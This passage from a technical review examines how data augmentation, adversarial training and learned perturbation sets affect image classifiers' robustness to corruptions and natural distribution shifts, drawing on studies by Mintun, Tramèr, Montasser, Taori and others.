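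Mintun and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with each of 512 schemes, one for every subset of nine basic transformations, five geometric and four of colour. For 12 of the 15 common corruptions, the rank correlation between a scheme's distance from the corruption and the network's error on it was above 0.6, so schemes closer to a corruption generally gave fewer errors on it. Brightness was an exception, possibly because it varies so much from picture to picture that the features represent it poorly.

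Part of this correlation may come from variety, because a scheme with more transformations has more chances to produce images close to any given corruption and may also train a better network for other reasons. But adding sideways shifts to a scheme brought it closer to motion blur specifically, with little effect on its distance from corruptions that look different. The schemes overlay several altered copies of a picture, and a few overlaid shifted copies look much like blur. In a separate test, where none of the schemes contained blur, geometric transformations clearly improved accuracy on motion blur but colour transformations didn't.

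When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of pictures with impulse noise and pictures with motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures were noisy. This supports the reply to the dimension argument, since only a few training pictures need to be close to a corruption.

The same idea predicts failure on corruptions unlike any in training. To test this, Mintun and colleagues chose new corruptions that lie far from the standard 15 in their feature space. Augmentation methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on these, though some still beat ordinary training. The experiment shows how transfer depends on similarity, but because all the corruptions were synthetic, it does not show how far real weather is from any training set.

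### Sets wide enough to change the label

A set widened until it covers all natural variation also contains images whose correct label has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such an image an invariance adversarial example if the classifier keeps its old prediction. In an ordinary adversarial example, the prediction changes although the correct label does not. Adversarial training on an overly wide set teaches the network to keep its prediction even when the correct label has changed.

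They demonstrated it on MNIST, where each pixel value could change by up to 0.3 or 0.4. For each test digit, their attack found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, then moved the test digit towards it. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The attack succeeded for 21% of the digits at the smaller limit and 37% at the larger one. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand at the larger limit, the label changed for 88%.

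One of the tested networks was proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's labels on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-edited digits, they matched on 12%. The proof is mathematically correct, but it covers a set in which many pictures no longer show the original digit.

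Robust networks also agreed with the new human labels less often than an ordinary network did. On the successful examples at the 0.4 limit, the ordinary network agreed 51% of the time, compared with 16% for a network trained adversarially with a limit of 0.3. In further tests, agreement fell as the training limit grew.

L2 distance is also a poor measure of how much the content of a natural photograph has changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, a change with an L2 length of 19, and showed that random noise of the same length was imperceptible. This makes it hard to extend a learned set to the images it misses by adding an L2 ball around each member. On Wong and Kolter's lighting photographs, an approximation error of 0.006 amounts to an L2 gap of about 20.5, and at 500 by 750 pixels the gap is about 100. A ball large enough to close either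 gap could also include images that contain a new object.

Widening the latent ball instead avoids arbitrary pixel changes, but the images it contains are hard to check. Wong and Kolter searched their CIFAR-10 set for the image least like the real corrupted one and found an average squared error of 0.17, about 30 times that of the closest image. Pixel error can't show whether an image still matches its label. Wong and Kolter point out that a large value isn't necessarily a fault, because any set of rotations contains a left-tilted digit that differs greatly from a right-tilted one.

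Pixel distance is also unlikely to have an easy replacement. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone with such a distance could classify every new image correctly by comparing it with one labelled image from each class and choosing the label of the nearest. Building the distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task. The same reasoning applies to a perturbation set for an image x that contains all the images with x's label and no others. A set for lighting or weather can be much smaller, since it only has to contain variants of one scene, but someone still has to judge when the scene stops being recognizable.

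Parametric perturbations can also counteract excessive invariance. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to L-infinity adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often than networks trained on L-infinity perturbations alone. Rotating and shifting digits brings images from different classes closer together, which makes it harder for the network to fit a large L-infinity ball around each image. But when the L-infinity limit was large, these networks still did worse than an ordinary network.

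The point at which the label changes also depends on the task. Motion blur may leave a car clearly recognizable but make its edges ambiguous, which matters for object detection because the labels include the object's position. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) notes that COCO-C, a detection benchmark with blurred pictures, doesn't address how this ambiguity changes the correct labels.

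### Learning theory for families of transformations

Suppose that the family of transformations is right. How many training examples does a classifier need to become reliable under all of them? Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, study this for a set H of possible classifiers and a family 𝒯 of transformations, and seek the classifier h that minimizes

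$$\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\;\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[h(T(x))\ne y\big]$$

The attacker here must choose one transformation for the whole population of images, which is easier to resist than a choice for each image.

The answer depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of images that a class of two-way classifiers can label in every possible combination. Let H∘𝒯 be the class of classifiers that first apply some T from the family and then some h from H. Theorem 2.1 states that, with probability 1 − δ, training on the worst transformation comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case error if the number of examples is of the order of

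$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H\circ\mathcal{T})+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

A larger family of transformations doesn't always require more data. If all the transformations are linear and the classifier's first layer can be any linear map W, then applying W to Tx is the same as applying the map WT to x. H already contains a classifier with WT as its first layer, so adding the transformations doesn't increase the VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues list rotations, shifts and masks among the linear transformations, and blur with a fixed kernel also qualifies. They say the result covers convolutional networks, but a convolutional layer with a small shared filter can't represent every linear map, so the argument doesn't directly apply to these networks. For a finite family, the VC dimension grows at most with the logarithm of the number of transformations, so a grid of rotations and shifts with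 twice as many points would require only slightly more data.

For other families, H can have a VC dimension of 1 while H∘𝒯 has one as large as desired (Theorem 2.2). Any method that returns a classifier from H then needs a correspondingly large number of examples. The bounds are also only qualitative for deep networks, because the known limit on a network's VC dimension grows faster than its number of weights. Networks often have millions of weights, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures.

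Training on too wide a family of transformations can produce a worse classifier, even with unlimited data. In an example by Montasser and colleagues, one classifier has errors of 1%, 1% and 49% under three transformations, and another has 49% under all three. Both have a worst-case error of 49%, so worst-case training does not favour the first. If the family includes fog too dense for anyone to see through, training may reduce accuracy in light fog for no benefit.

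One paper proposes choosing the classifier that keeps its error below a threshold ε on as many transformations as possible. Theorem 4.1 guarantees that, with enough data, this classifier's error is at most 3ε on at least as many transformations as any classifier in the hypothesis class H can handle with an error of at most ε/3. Nobody has to decide in advance which transformations are too hard. The paper's only experiment involves learning functions of bit strings, so how well the rule would work on photographs is an open question.

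The paper also contains a general argument for coverage, based on a theorem of Brenier. Under mild conditions, some transformation turns any distribution of images into any other, so a rich enough family could turn a collection of clear photographs into the distribution of foggy ones. But the theorem matches the collections only as wholes and doesn't guarantee that each stop sign remains a stop sign, a problem that image translators trained on unpaired pictures also have. Montasser and colleagues assume separately that the transformations preserve labels. Their guarantees cover only the transformations in the family, so researchers have to test on photographs whether the family contains anything like real weather.

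### Evidence from real photographs

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet classifiers on synthetic changes and on unmodified photographs from other collections. More accurate classifiers usually do better everywhere, so they first worked out the accuracy β that an ordinary classifier with the same standard accuracy would be expected to reach on the new photographs. Effective robustness is the difference

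$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

For their main comparison, they used ImageNetV2, a set of photographs that Recht and colleagues had collected to reproduce the ImageNet test set. Among the classifiers trained with extra data or a robustness method, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to synthetic corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to Lp attacks. A classifier's robustness to synthetic changes therefore barely predicted its robustness on the new photographs. Training on much larger datasets helped most, but the best such model only reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

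This is strong evidence against treating a good corruption score as a sign of general robustness, but weaker evidence about whether training on fog helps in real fog. ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in which photographs people collected and selected, and nobody chose them for their weather, blur or lighting. A fog perturbation set is not designed to cover that difference.

Adversarial training did better on two other tests. In one, Taori and colleagues used two collections of short video sequences and counted a classifier as correct only if it labelled every frame near a chosen one correctly. The neighbouring frames form a small perturbation set made of real pictures. Networks adversarially trained on Lp-bounded perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on the other. But their ordinary accuracy was so much lower that ResNet-50s with this training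 still scored 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on the sequences than ResNet-50s without it.

The other was ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions. On it, one adversarially trained network with a modified architecture had an effective robustness of 22.7 points, and its accuracy was 5.7 points higher than its ordinary counterpart's. The renditions lie far outside any Lp ball used in training, so coverage can't explain this gain. The gain fits the view that adversarial training can remove fragile features, but it was measured on only one network.

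Real blur gives a more direct comparison, because ImageNet-C contains synthetic versions of the same effect. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. According to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), the photographs were found by searching Flickr for the class name and the word "blurry". Every method that helped on ImageNet-C, including larger networks, pretraining and diverse data augmentation, also helped on these photographs. The lowest error came from combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, neither of which uses the real photographs.

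The blur result in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* is good evidence that robustness to a synthetic change can carry over to its natural counterpart. But the paper's conclusion that ImageNet-C can track performance on real corruptions is too broad to rest on one kind of corruption. Larger networks and pretraining also tend to raise accuracy on clear pictures, so some of the agreement may reflect better classifiers in general, the effect that Taori and colleagues subtract. Diverse augmentation also failed to help on two other collections of real photographs, whose changes leave textures intact.

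For real lighting, the comparison depends on the available data. Plain training on real lighting variations beat adversarial training on Wong and Kolter's learned set. But when Robey and colleagues had labelled photographs only of dark house numbers, a learned model of brightness helped a great deal. That model had learned from unlabelled bright photographs, so it covered variation that somebody had already recorded.
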